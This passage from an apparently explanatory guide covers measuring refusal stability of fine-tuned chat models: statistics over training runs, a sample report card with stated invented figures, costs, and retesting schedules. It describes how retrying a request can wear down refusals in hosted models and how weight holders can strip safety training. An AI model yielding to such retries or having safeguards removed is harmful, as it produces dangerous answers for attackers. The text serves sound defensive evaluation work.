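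Five runs also give only a rough idea of the spread. If the measured standard deviation is 4 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 2.4 to 11.5. The next run can land well away from the average as well. If five runs average 8% compliance with a standard deviation of 4 points, the firm should allow for a sixth run as high as about 17%:

8 + 2.13 × 4 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 17.3

The 2.13 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for having only five runs. The calculation assumes that results across runs follow a bell curve, and one bad seed among several good ones, as with Qwen3 14B, doesn't fit that assumption. This is another reason to test each month's weights even when the recipe has a good record.

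### A report card

The results should fit on one page. The example below uses invented numbers for a shipped 4-bit build and the original chat model, with ten answers to each of 440 harmful requests at temperature 0.7.

| | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate (95% interval) | 2.3% (1.2–3.3) | 7.3% (5.5–9.1) |
| Requests with no compliant answers | 410 | 352 |
| Requests with 1 or 2 | 18 | 48 |
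| Requests with 3 to 7 | 8 | 26 |
| Requests with 8 to 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Flip rate in ten answers | 6.6% | 18.6% |
| Greedy flips from the original | | 19 to compliance, 4 to refusal |
| Worst condition: requests written as tickets | 2.9% | 12.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 4% |
| Accuracy on the firm's task | 71% | 93% |

With greedy decoding, this fine-tuned model would comply with 23 requests, or 5.2%. In ten sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 88 requests. The distribution also helps with the repair, because the 14 requests that the model nearly always complies with may share a topic on which the firm can fix its behavior, while the 48 that it complied with once or twice probably don't.

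The card gives the whole distribution because any single cut-off for "unstable" requests is arbitrary. At Larsen's threshold of 0.8 on the stability index, 10.4% of requests count as unstable for Llama 3.1 8B. For the same answers, the figure would be 6.2% at a threshold of 0.7 and 17.6% at 0.9.

A report should state the number of answers alongside the flip rate. It should also give the number of conditions tested alongside the result for the worst one, because the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high. A firm that ships a training recipe should also report the compliance rate of every training run, including discarded runs.

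### What the test costs

Suppose the firm adds 260 harmless and borderline requests, for 700 in all. Collecting ten answers to each request from both models produces 14,000 answers. Greedy answers from the fine-tuned model under four conditions (normal serving, a second batch size, a restart and the uncompressed build) add 2,800, and 300 answers to each of the 30 most dangerous requests add 9,000. Thinking Machines measured a standard engine running an 8-billion-parameter model at 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. At that speed, all 25,800 answers would take about 11 minutes, but long answers would take several times as long.

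Reviewers' time is the larger expense. If they read both answers in 60 changed pairs and 100 unchanged ones, at a minute per answer, they need more than five hours. Training five times can also be cheap for a small job. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 per run, so five runs would cost about $87. For a large model with a lot of data, the extra runs may cost more than everything else, but a firm that ships only one set of weights can skip them.

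### Is the average enough?

Someone could object that only the average compliance rate matters. If a million people each send one harmful request, the expected number of harmful answers is a million times the average rate, whether the model always answers a few requests or occasionally answers many. On this view, the money spent on measuring flips would be better spent on measuring the average precisely.

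This is mostly right for mild harms that add up one answer at a time, such as insults, if people ask only once. It fails when they try again. Among the model-request pairs in Larsen's data with at least one compliant answer, 69% would be expected to produce one within five tries. That figure leaves out most requests with very rare compliance, but it shows that a few retries can overcome some refusals.

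The average compliance rate is a worse measure for severe harms. If the model always answers one request out of 440, that request adds only 0.23 percentage points to the rate, far less than the margin of error in most tests. But if the request is for instructions to make a toxin, the first good answer causes most of the damage. The firm should set a separate limit for each such request, so that good behavior on other requests can't make up for a failure.

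How much this matters also depends on who controls the weights. Kaya notes that someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety training directly, so they don't need to retry a request 300 times. Repeated sampling is more relevant to a hosted model, where an attacker can only keep asking. The firm can also limit retries on a hosted model or check its answers with a separate filter. It should run the final test both with and without these protections, because a filter that catches everything in the test may hide the fact that the model would fail badly without it.

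### When to test again

A result applies to the weights and conditions that the firm tested. The size of the next test can depend on what changed.

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New weights, adapter or way of merging adapters | Full test |
| New quantized build or cache format | Full test, compared with the previous build |
| New system prompt, chat template, language, temperature or length limit | Sampled test under the new setting |
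| New engine version, GPU type or batch limit | Greedy test first, then a sampled test if more labels change than after a restart |
| New judge or judge prompt | New labels for the stored answers of both models |
| New base model | Full test with a new baseline |

The firm should store every answer, not just its label. Otherwise it can't tell whether a new judge or a new model caused a change.

Customers of a hosted service may have to retest on the provider's schedule. OpenAI gave three months' notice that it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and all fine-tuned copies on January 14, 2027. Microsoft lists March 31, 2027 as the retirement date for its GPT-4o deployments. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. Representative requests for a support bot will include very few harmful ones, so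 a firm that follows this advice literally could switch models without testing refusals.

OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation tools to close on November 30, 2026, so firms that kept their refusal tests there need to move them by then. Microsoft's customers can copy a fine-tuned model to another region, and they should run at least the greedy test on the copy because the hardware there may differ.

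A provider can change its servers without notice, so a firm that depends on a hosted model should also rerun a small fixed set of requests regularly, perhaps every week. The set should include some requests that the model refuses firmly and some on which it wavers. Results on the second kind will shift with small changes that may not matter much. If the model complies with a request it had refused 300 times in a row, the firm has good reason to run the full test that day.
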